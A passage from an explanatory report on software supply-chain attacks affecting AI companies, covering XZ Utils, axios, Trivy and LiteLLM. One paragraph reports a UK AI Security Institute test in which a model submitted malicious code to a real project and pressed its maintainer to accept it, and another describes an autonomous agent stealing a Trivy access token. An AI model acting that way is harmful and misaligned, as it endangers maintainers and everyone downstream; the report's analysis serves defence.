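A licence doesn't settle who is to blame as fully as Depierre suggests. Brockmeier points out that libxml2's website once advertised the library's quality and promised to deal with bugs "in a timely fashion", and that open-source advocates spent years persuading companies to trust such projects. A company that believed them in 2004 was hardly reckless, but it is harder to excuse one that has made billions since then without checking whether anybody still maintained the library.

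For an AI company, accepting the duty would mean vetting packages before installing them, limiting what they can reach on its machines, and being ready to repair them if the maintainer is away. The company could also delay updates. In November 2025, William Woodruff argued for cooldowns, under which a new version is not installed until it has been public for a set time. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and that eight did their damage within a window of less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have avoided them. Woodruff estimates that cooldowns could cut exposure by 80 to 90 per cent and notes that they cost almost nothing to set up. The sample may make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because it can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

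After attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) advised teams to require exact versions of important packages, check each file against a known fingerprint, and compare published files with the public source code. For production systems, it recommended downloading only from a private copy of the registry that holds approved versions. Mozilla.ai also used the post to invite readers to switch to its own competing program. Few teams had taken even the simplest of these steps. Willison (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have kept the bad releases out.

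Mozilla.ai concedes that some of its measures are stopgaps that don't scale across hundreds of dependencies. A large company could employ people to approve packages, but a team of three running vLLM can't read the source of everything it installs. A delay takes much less work, which is probably why it has become the most popular part of the programme.

Paterson calls waiting to install new releases free-riding, because a cautious team is safe only if less cautious ones install the bad version first and somebody notices the harm. Woodruff replies that the team is relying mainly on security companies, which have a commercial interest in finding malware quickly. Both can be right about different attacks, since a scanner may catch crude malware within hours, while a subtler release might go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

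Delays also hold back security fixes. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, acknowledges this drawback and recommends following security warnings closely so that users can install urgent fixes without waiting. That requires somebody to read the warnings, and the user's staff may be as stretched as the maintainer.

### Find and fix flaws with AI

Advocates of AI repair think skilled human attention need not remain scarce, whereas the other three approaches all assume that it will. Cesarano and Monperrus's 48 projects depend on 309 million lines of code, far more than auditors could plausibly read, and many small libraries have probably never been audited. A model can read code at any hour, without the boredom that affects human auditors, and costs the same for a neglected library as for a famous one.

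Models can already do useful work of this kind. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites Google's figures for CodeMender, an AI agent that contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some in projects of up to 4.5 million lines. A good human team might match that rate of about three fixes a week, but models have improved a lot since then. Quintin used the PHP flaws to argue for funding, but they are also an argument for AI, because researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026).

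The advocates' most urgent argument is that attackers have the same tools. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Projects have traditionally kept serious flaws secret until a fix was ready, but that secrecy protects users less if a small change in the public code is enough to reveal the flaw. If attackers are going to search open-source code anyway, defenders would do well to search it first. Companies have begun to organise for this. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes an industry racing to secure the open-source software it depends on.

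Some of the strongest supporters of AI repair acknowledge that finding flaws is only part of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, maintainers received at most one report for every twenty findings. Some of the other findings may have been duplicates, but without the sorting, maintainers would have had to go through all of them.

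Zorz also reports doubts from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. They argue that AI has made it easy to write and submit code, but the people who decide what enters the official version still have to judge it themselves. Better models may raise the quality of submissions without reducing their number. In an abandoned project, like those in Nesbitt's survey, a correct fix from an AI may get no further than one from a human volunteer.

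### Where the views fit together

tqdm, the progress-bar library that vLLM uses, could benefit from all four approaches at once. A sponsor could pay for a third maintainer, PyPI could stop accepting stored tokens, a company running vLLM could wait a week before installing new versions of tqdm, and an AI system could search the library for mistakes.

Suppose a thief then copied a token that could publish tqdm. If PyPI no longer accepted such tokens, the theft would achieve nothing. If PyPI still accepted them, the week's delay would probably protect the company, as long as somebody else noticed the bad release in time. An extra maintainer might notice it, but the AI search for mistakes in existing code would not help. Suppose instead that tqdm had contained an accidental flaw for five years. Neither the delay nor the ban on tokens would help. The AI search might find the flaw, and the extra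 maintainer could check the fix and publish it.

Several advocates already combine these approaches. Depierre would gladly become a supplier, at a fair price and under a different licence, so a company could meet its responsibility by paying for the work. Valsorda, who recommends safer logins and workflows, belongs to Geomys, a group of professional maintainers that companies pay on retainer. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) reports that OpenSSF, which campaigns for safer registries, announced in November 2026 a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI. Package managers, the programs that install packages, are adding opt-in cooldowns, which Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* attributes to pressure from well-known developers, including Woodruff.

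The views also conflict. Registries and maintainers compete for some of the same donations, and the signatories of the 2025 letter admit that foundations sometimes divert scarce funds from maintainers to running infrastructure. Madhavapeddy wants fixes to reach users faster, while a cooldown delays every release, including fixes. Exempting security fixes would help, but an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested exempting only releases that come with a public vulnerability notice, since attackers might not want to draw attention to their work. Another replied that anyone can issue such a notice.

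### Five questions that divide them

A company with unlimited money and staff could adopt every proposal. Most have to choose, and the choice depends on five questions.

1. Did thin maintenance or lack of money cause the known compromises? Valsorda's survey points mostly to phishing, risky automation and stolen credentials, but it records how attackers got in, not whether the maintainer was exhausted, unpaid or working alone. For each case one would have to ask whether a second reviewer or a salary would have changed the outcome.

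2. Does money improve security? A grant may pay for extra review, for new features, or for hours that the maintainer would have worked anyway. If donors prefer well-run projects, funded projects will look safer even where the money changed nothing.

3. Do release checks stop attacks? Mozilla.ai writes that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", meaning the theft of publishing credentials. Attackers may simply move to a different route, such as the pipeline itself, and some checks protect users only if their installers look at the results.

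4. Does AI relieve maintainers or overload them? It may do both, depending on who sorts the findings and whether each one comes with a usable fix. The number of flaws found is a poor measure unless one also knows how many hours maintainers spent on each real one.

5. Who owes the cost? Evidence can't settle this one alone. Even if paying maintainers worked perfectly, it wouldn't follow that a particular company had to pay, and Depierre's argument would stand even if every safeguard failed. The registry operators want contributions to rise with use. The European Union has begun to assign duties by law through its Cyber Resilience Act, which the same operators say is adding to their paperwork.

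## Attacks that exploited an overstretched maintainer

The clearest case of an attacker exploiting thin maintenance involved XZ Utils, a library and set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and Linux systems came to use it widely, even to compress the core of the operating system. By 2021 Collin was maintaining the project alone and without pay. Over the next two years and four months, someone using the name Jia Tan earned Collin's trust, became a maintainer and published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of other people's machines.

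### How a helper gained control of XZ Utils

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages. Jia Tan's first contribution, in October 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors, and more changes followed, also harmless. In April 2022 a stranger, Jigar Kumar, began complaining that one of these changes had not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the library. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that "my resources are too limited", and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

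The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest. Collin denied it, said that long-term mental health issues had got in the way, and pointed out that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized, then suggested giving one of the two versions to somebody else. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into sharing control.

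Collin gradually shared control of XZ Utils with Jia Tan, who was changing the code directly by the end of December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. That month Jia Tan also redirected the reports from Google's automated bug-hunting service, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled. Bug reports sent to the project's own address went to both Collin and Jia Tan.

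On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, the first release with the backdoor. Most of the harmful code was in the project's public files, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release file that Linux distributors download.

### Freund's discovery, and the systems the backdoor reached

OpenSSH, the program usually used to log in to a remote Linux machine, doesn't need the XZ compression library. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three widely used Linux distributions, had modified OpenSSH to load a library from systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, and that library needed XZ. This transitive dependency brought Collin's hobby project into the program that controls remote access. Distributions that had not made the modification, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, were not vulnerable to this attack.

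Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving odd warnings. Freund (2024) recalls first suspecting that someone had tampered only with Debian's copy of xz. Freund warned the distributors privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and made the discovery public a day later in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The Intercept (2024) credits this accidental find with averting "a large-scale security catastrophe".

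By then the bad versions had got into Debian's two development branches, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Debian's stable release was unaffected. Linux Compatible also listed notices from Gentoo, Arch and Kali, and observed that most of the affected distributions were very new or continuously updated. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the newest version on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, concluded that the attack had affected very few systems, but still reinstalled every company machine that ran the affected versions.

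The attacker may have been in a hurry. On 29 February an outside developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ, and the project accepted the change five days later. The change was meant only to trim unnecessary dependencies, but it would apparently have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that news of this plan made the attacker move sooner, and haste could explain the faults that Freund noticed.

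### What XZ does and does not show about AI systems

The machines that train and serve AI models mostly run Linux, and their administrators log in through OpenSSH. If the XZ backdoor had reached the stable versions of Debian or Ubuntu, the attacker could have run commands on many of those machines without a password, and from there perhaps reached model weights, cloud keys and customers' documents. A team that checked every Python package vLLM depends on would not have found the backdoor, because XZ came with the operating system.

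There is no sign that the attacker was interested in AI or that any AI company lost anything. New software takes a long time to reach a stable distribution, and that delay protected AI companies along with banks and hospitals. A shorter delay would have helped less. Anyone who installed version 5.6.0 after waiting seven days, the period central to Woodruff's cooldown proposal, would have had the backdoor for more than three weeks before Freund's warning. Even the long delay helped only because Freund was running the development version and was curious about slow logins.

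Compromised copies of software can also remain available after a fix is released. AI teams often start from a container image, a ready-made bundle of an operating system and its libraries. According to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*, in August 2025 the security firm Binarly found several Debian images that still contained the backdoor on Docker Hub, a public store of container images. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, which they considered historical artifacts. The danger is probably small, since containers seldom run a login server, but a team could still unknowingly build on one of these images.

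### Whether money or another reviewer would have saved XZ

A salary might have let Collin answer contributors faster and given Kumar and Ens less to complain about. But Collin blamed the delays on ill health more than lack of money, and had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer. Collin wrote on the project's mailing list that a co-maintainer would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in the library. Few volunteers have all three, but Jia Tan appeared to. Money would probably have helped most if someone had spent it on a second programmer, hired openly and known to an employer, because Collin would then have had less need of a stranger's help.

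XZ got a second maintainer, the usual remedy for thin maintenance, but that maintainer was the attacker. An honest colleague reading the code might also have missed the backdoor. Four days after the first bad release, a change to XZ included a tiny typing error that quietly switched off a protective feature. The records list Collin as the person who entered the change. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error, although Jia Tan may have forged the name. The disguised test files were even harder to review, because such files contain data that people can't read by eye, and XZ had always had some.

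Anyone who compared the release file with the public code would have found the activating script, but it might not have aroused suspicion, because XZ's releases routinely included extra scripts of that type. Arch Linux responded by building XZ directly from the public code, so a script hidden only in the release file would no longer be included. Stronger login security would not have stopped the attack, because Jia Tan used a genuine account with rights that Collin had granted.

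AI agents can now put maintainers under similar pressure. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to an institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the institute found no real-world harm. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both examine the test.

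### One stressful week: chalk and debug

Most attackers use faster methods than spending two years earning a maintainer's trust. On 8 September 2025, attackers used a fake email to persuade Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most used packages on npm, to "reset" the second step of a two-step login. They obtained Junon's password and login code and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages.

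Junon apologised the same day for not paying more attention and mentioned "a stressful week", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido interviewed Junon soon afterwards. "You never asked for that responsibility," Junon said. Eriksen's *We Got Lucky* describes how Junon began writing small utilities as a teenager, joined chalk after contributing fixes, and inherited debug from earlier maintainers. One of the utilities, for rearranging lists of values, had reached 300 million downloads a week.

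The 18 packages together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week, and the security firm JFrog estimated that users downloaded the malicious versions 2.6 million times. Two hours of ordinary traffic comes to about 31 million downloads (2.6 billion × 2/168), so perhaps one download in twelve was of a bad version. Downloads aren't spread evenly over the week, and some bad versions disappeared within an hour, but the low share suggests that most installers were tied to older versions.

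Experts disagree about how much harm this did. Another security firm, Wiz, found the malicious code in 10 per cent of the cloud environments it monitors. Melissa Bischoping of the software company Tanium told organisations not to panic, because the chance that they had downloaded the packages in those few hours and shipped them in their own software was close to zero. Both may be right, since code can sit on a company's build machine without reaching a customer. The attackers also targeted only cryptocurrency payments made through web browsers, and estimates of their takings range from $20 to about $67. Code designed to copy cloud keys from those same machines could have done far more damage.

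People with good salaries fall for fake emails too, though a salary might have made Junon's week less stressful. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep said that people were discussing the malware within 15 minutes, that maintainers took down some of the packages after an hour, and that npm removed the rest within two hours. Junon was locked out at the time, so the maintainers who acted were presumably colleagues with rights to the same packages. They could not stop the release, because npm let a single account publish without anyone else's approval.

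The passkeys that Valsorda recommends would probably have prevented the incident, because Junon would have had nothing to give away. A faster response from npm would also have helped. Junon was locked out of the account for nearly 12 hours and could reach npm only through a public help form.

### Axios and the fake company

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web, and it has more than 100 million downloads a week. Its attackers in March 2026 took far more trouble than Junon's. Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published a post-mortem, which the security researcher known as Solar Designer (2026) quotes at length in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. According to Solar Designer, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing online workspace with what appeared to be staff and other open-source maintainers. About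 two weeks after the first approach, they controlled his computer because he had installed what looked like a missing update for a video meeting.

The first malicious version of axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second followed 39 minutes later. VentureBeat reports that the security firm Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and counted at least 135 infected systems among its own customers. Users noticed at about 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the warnings. At 01:38 another project member, DigitalBrainJS, told users about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

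DigitalBrainJS, an Axios collaborator, noticed the attack but could not shut out the hijacked account. Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware* explains that the collaborator had no administrator rights and had to ask npm's staff to step in. The staff took another 97 minutes. Axios therefore had a second person on the project, but only one person's account had full control during the attack.

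Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026) found that the attackers had used stolen credentials to upload the files directly, bypassing the project's signed release pipeline. The project still allowed direct uploads, and disabling them would have made Saayman's credentials less useful. VentureBeat's claim that Saayman had adopted every defence the security community recommended therefore seems too generous. A stronger login alone might not have been enough, because the attackers controlled the computer on which Saayman logged in.

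Paying the maintainer a salary probably would not have stopped this deception. An engineer at a large company could have accepted the same invitation, though an employer might have provided a separate, locked-down computer for publishing releases. The attackers were also well resourced. Axios' *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026) reported that Google's researchers had linked the attack to a suspected North Korean group within a day (the news site has no connection with the package). In July, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributed the chalk and debug compromise to the same group as the axios attack.

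Amazon links this group to North Korea, but has only medium confidence that it carried out the attacks. Muncaster (2026), in *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that Amazon based the attribution on shared code and techniques, and that it thinks a smaller compromise in March 2025 was probably a trial run. Amazon also warned that attackers often behave like real maintainers for weeks or months before publishing anything harmful. If the attribution is right, one group targeted two maintainers whose packages together are part of most JavaScript software. Helping those two maintainers would have cost much less than protecting every company that used their work.

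### A second person with the right to publish

DigitalBrainJS could have acted sooner with full rights to the project, but a second account with full rights also gives attackers a second target. Suppose each maintainer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year. With one publisher, the yearly chance of a hijacked release is 1 in 1,000. If a second person can also publish alone, it rises to about 1 in 500, although that person may be able to stop the damage sooner. If every release needs both people's approval, an attacker has to take over both accounts, and the chance falls to 1 in a million.

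The rate is invented, and attacks on two maintainers are probably not independent, since a group that studies one can study both, and a fake company can invite both to the same meeting. Still, judging by the arithmetic, the rule for publishing seems to matter more than the number of maintainers. Joint approval would probably have stopped the attacks on Junon and Saayman, as long as the attackers couldn't use a hijacked account to switch it off. It might have failed with XZ, because Jia Tan would have given one approval and Collin, who was tired and already trusted Jia Tan, might have given the other.

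Joint approval also means that a project with two maintainers can't publish an urgent security fix while one of them is ill or on holiday. The rule suits a project with three or four active maintainers, any two of whom can approve a release. Many of the packages in npow's and Nesbitt's counts have only one maintainer.

### How the axios attack reached OpenAI

OpenAI was among the companies whose systems installed the malicious version of axios. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026), the company reported that an automated process for preparing its Mac applications had downloaded and run it. That process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that ChatGPT's desktop application, the coding tool Codex and the Atlas browser come from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made harmful programs look like OpenAI's.

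OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order of the steps in the process. It replaced the certificate anyway, brought in outside investigators, and worked with Apple to block new software signed with the old one. Mac users had until 8 May to update their applications. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

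The attack reached OpenAI through a JavaScript library used in preparing desktop applications. It did not target a model or the Python packages that train and serve models, so even a complete list of the packages under OpenAI's models might have omitted that library.

OpenAI blamed its own configuration, not Saayman. The process identified one of its components by a label that can be moved to newer code, when it should have named an exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. The bad versions of axios were public for less than three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept them out. In this case the user could have applied the easiest fix, as Depierre would expect, and it would have worked regardless of how many maintainers axios had.

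After the incident, OpenAI sped up its work on such protections, including a minimum age for packages and tighter control of the credentials in its release pipeline. An attack on another set of npm packages, from a project called TanStack, still affected the company. OpenAI again found no sign that anyone had misused its certificates, but decided to revoke another one on 12 June 2026.

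## Compromised releases of AI packages, from PyTorch to LiteLLM

XZ Utils, chalk and axios are general-purpose packages, and nobody seems to have attacked them to reach AI companies. Attackers have also compromised packages made specifically for AI. Most of these are backed by a company, so they are a good test of whether attackers succeed mainly where maintainers lack money.

### The wrong torchtriton

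Besides its stable versions, PyTorch offers a "nightly" build made from the newest code, for people who want to try unfinished features. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux needed a library called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own download site. Somebody uploaded a harmful package to PyPI under the same name. As SecurityWeek explains, Python's installer installed the PyPI copy by default, so people who installed the nightly build also got the harmful package.

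AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the exposure from 25 December to 30 December, when PyTorch announced the problem. The package collected files and system information from users' machines. According to the security firm Wiz (2022), its creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which the victims could not check.

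Nobody had broken into an account or changed PyTorch's own code, and users of the stable version were safe. The team renamed the library and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that no one else could take the new name. It could have registered a placeholder beforehand for almost nothing. Cybersecurity Help's *PyTorch dependency chain compromised in a supply chain attack* notes that PyTorch was by then under the Linux Foundation, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason it hadn't.

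### Ultralytics and the token nobody revoked

The company Ultralytics publishes a package of the same name that runs YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into two of the package's releases. They exploited an automated workflow that gave outside submissions too much access, a weakness also described in Valsorda's survey. They added the harmful code while the pipeline was building the release files, so it didn't appear in the public source code. The first compromised version was on PyPI for about 12 hours.

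Two days later the attackers published two more compromised releases. They apparently used an old publishing token, which still worked even though Ultralytics had already moved to trusted publishing.

### Trivy, the scanner that stole secrets

Trivy is an open-source program, developed by the security company Aqua Security, that scans other software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their release pipelines.

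SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token from Trivy's project. It got in through a badly configured workflow, of the same general kind as the one at Ultralytics 14 months earlier. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect nearly all the version labels of Trivy's add-on for automated workflows to harmful code. Projects that had chosen an old, trusted version of the add-on by its label now received the attackers' version.

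The security firm Socket noticed unusual activity about an hour and a half later, according to the advisory *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). The harmful version's label disappeared at 23:13 UTC, five and a half hours after the release. Malicious Trivy images were also available on Docker Hub for about ten hours over the following weekend.

A security scanner is a useful target for attackers who want to steal credentials. Companies install scanners in their pipelines because they care about security, and many pipelines run them alongside the credentials for everything else.

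### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

A machine that runs LiteLLM often holds keys to several model providers. BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM, used Trivy to check its code and always installed the newest version of Trivy.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three causes. The scanner was unpinned, the pipeline ran all its steps in one shared environment, and that environment held the publishing tokens as stored secrets. The compromised scanner could therefore read the PyPI token, which it didn't need for scanning.

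The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Early accounts disagreed about how they did it. CloudSEK, a company that tracks hacking groups, said the poisoned build had published the releases, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the attackers had bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts describe different stages of one attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* fits that explanation, since it says Trivy exposed a token and the malicious releases followed.

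Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and keys to model providers. The first did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. The second ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the developers had fixed the exact version of every package in it. The developers had not done the same in their pipeline.

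### A crash gives the malware away

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, with discovering the compromise. McMahon installed LiteLLM unintentionally, through a plugin in the code editor Cursor that depended on it. The plugin fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

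A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that McMahon had to force the laptop to restart at 11:09, with 11,000 processes running, and then began investigating with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The first suspected cause was a runaway loop in Claude Code itself. By 11:40 they had found the malware, and at 11:58 McMahon confirmed that PyPI was still offering it. A public warning was up by 12:04, 72 minutes after the upload.

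The attackers, or somebody helping them, tried to suppress the public warning about LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the report on the project page as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A week later, the people who attacked axios similarly deleted users' warnings.

Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for far longer. Like the XZ backdoor, which Freund found after noticing slow logins, it was discovered largely because the attackers were sloppy.

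### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM said that the compromised versions were on PyPI for "about 40 minutes". FutureSearch, the discoverer's company, put it at 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads in its follow-up, *LiteLLM Hack*. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* said they were available for at least two hours. PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

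PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because the registry has the records and its timings agree with independent evidence. PyPI reported that the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload. That is 11:58, when McMahon emailed PyPI's security team. If the 40- and 46-minute estimates were correct, the files would already have been gone, but McMahon had just downloaded one. PyPI's figures put the block at about 13:11. SOCRadar and The Hacker News were still giving the 40-minute figure in August.

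A company checking whether it was affected would have missed nearly two hours of exposure if it searched its records only for the 40 minutes. LiteLLM gave users safer advice than its estimate implied, telling them to treat anything installed before 16:00 as suspect.

Not every download produced a new victim, because some pipelines downloaded the package repeatedly. About 31 per cent of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were also of the first version, which harmed only people who loaded the server component. PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic of roughly 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of all installations were taking whatever version was newest.

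The same attackers also hijacked telnyx, a package for making phone calls and sending messages, and the malicious version stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI automatically blocks a package once enough trusted people have reported it. This system did block telnyx, but it took nearly two hours from the first report, longer than PyPI's staff had taken with LiteLLM.

### What the August figures count

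The attack returned to the news in August 2026 with much larger numbers. CloudSEK had obtained about 434,000 files the thieves had collected and matched them to more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Siemens and Volkswagen. The headline of CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* called the files "More Than 434,000 CI/CD Pipelines", and Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, also referred to hundreds of thousands of pipelines.

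CloudSEK told The Hacker News that each file corresponds roughly to one run of one job, and a busy pipeline may run hundreds of times a day, so one pipeline can produce many files. A match between a file and a company doesn't prove that anyone used the file's contents. Volkswagen's entry lists 2,242 runs and no secrets, while SOCRadar found another entry with 3,459 secrets from only six files. CloudSEK would not say whether it had warned the organisations it named or whether any disputed their inclusion.

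Most of the exposure did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations' records and found that 2,085 of them, or 95 per cent, first appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers had published the bad version of Trivy. Only 103 organisations appeared for the first time on the day of the LiteLLM attack. That is not a ceiling on LiteLLM's victims, because an organisation already caught through Trivy could have installed LiteLLM too, and the files come from automated pipelines, so the laptops and servers that also installed it may be missing. But "the LiteLLM breach" is a poor name for a collection made mostly through Trivy. (SOCRadar and StepSecurity (2026), which counted 78,330 distinct secrets in the same data, both sell protection against such attacks.)

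The data gives some idea of what thieves find in these pipelines. SOCRadar counted 321 organisations with exposed Amazon cloud keys and 157 with exposed OpenAI keys. TechRadar reported that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft. In July the FBI had warned that criminals would probably keep using them long after the original attack.

A few cases of harm are confirmed. The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account and copy about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Checkmarx said that intruders had used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter its code repositories and publish malicious files. Neither case involved LiteLLM.

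### What happened at Mercor

The best-known victim of the compromised LiteLLM releases is Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers, so the company's files might reveal what leading laboratories are training their models to do.

Mercor has confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM. It told The Record that it was one of thousands of affected companies, had moved promptly to contain the problem and had hired outside investigators. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called this the first official acknowledgement by any victim of the campaign.

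What the intruders took is much less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and released a sample that included internal messages. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, since investigators had linked the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. According to Fortune, claims that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed.

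The breach seems to have hurt Mercor's business without crippling it. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation.

### The May wave

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido found another coordinated attack, now known as Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which programs use to access the French company Mistral's models. The TanStack packages that affected OpenAI were part of the same attack. SOCRadar attributes the attacks on TanStack and Mistral to TeamPCP.

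LiteLLM was unaffected this time, although it sends requests to Mistral's models. Its developers had written the few lines needed to contact Mistral's service directly and had never installed Mistral's package. Avoiding a dependency protects a project whatever the state of the other project's security, but it also means more code to maintain, which is a burden for a small team.

### LiteLLM again, through the official pipeline

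After the March attack, BerriAI stopped all releases and rebuilt its pipeline, separating the steps and replacing stored tokens with short-lived credentials. It brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate and advertised for a security engineer. By October, LiteLLM had a director of security, Oliver Jensen. One authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it.

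On 21 October the rebuilt pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Two days later, Jensen and a colleague published an unusually frank account of what went wrong, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

The incident began on 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents into a public repository. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

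The experimental tool held an access token so that its agents could propose code changes. That task requires few permissions, but the token had the full rights of the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens and search the company's other systems, mainly for keys to AI models, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

Some of the new safeguards held at first. The attacker tried to change the release process through the normal approval procedure, but failed because very few people could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's rights to turn off the restrictions, which was more likely to attract attention, and pointed the pipeline at a different copy of the code.

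The last barrier was the approval of the release. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to ship fixes more often, so any two engineers could now approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

This incident weakens the argument for joint approval, because the attacker obtained both approvals through a single forgotten key. The office device would have been a better second check, because someone with only stolen tokens could not reach it. But Wang concedes that an attacker with the owner's rights could also have removed the rule requiring the device.

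### An alarm at five in the morning

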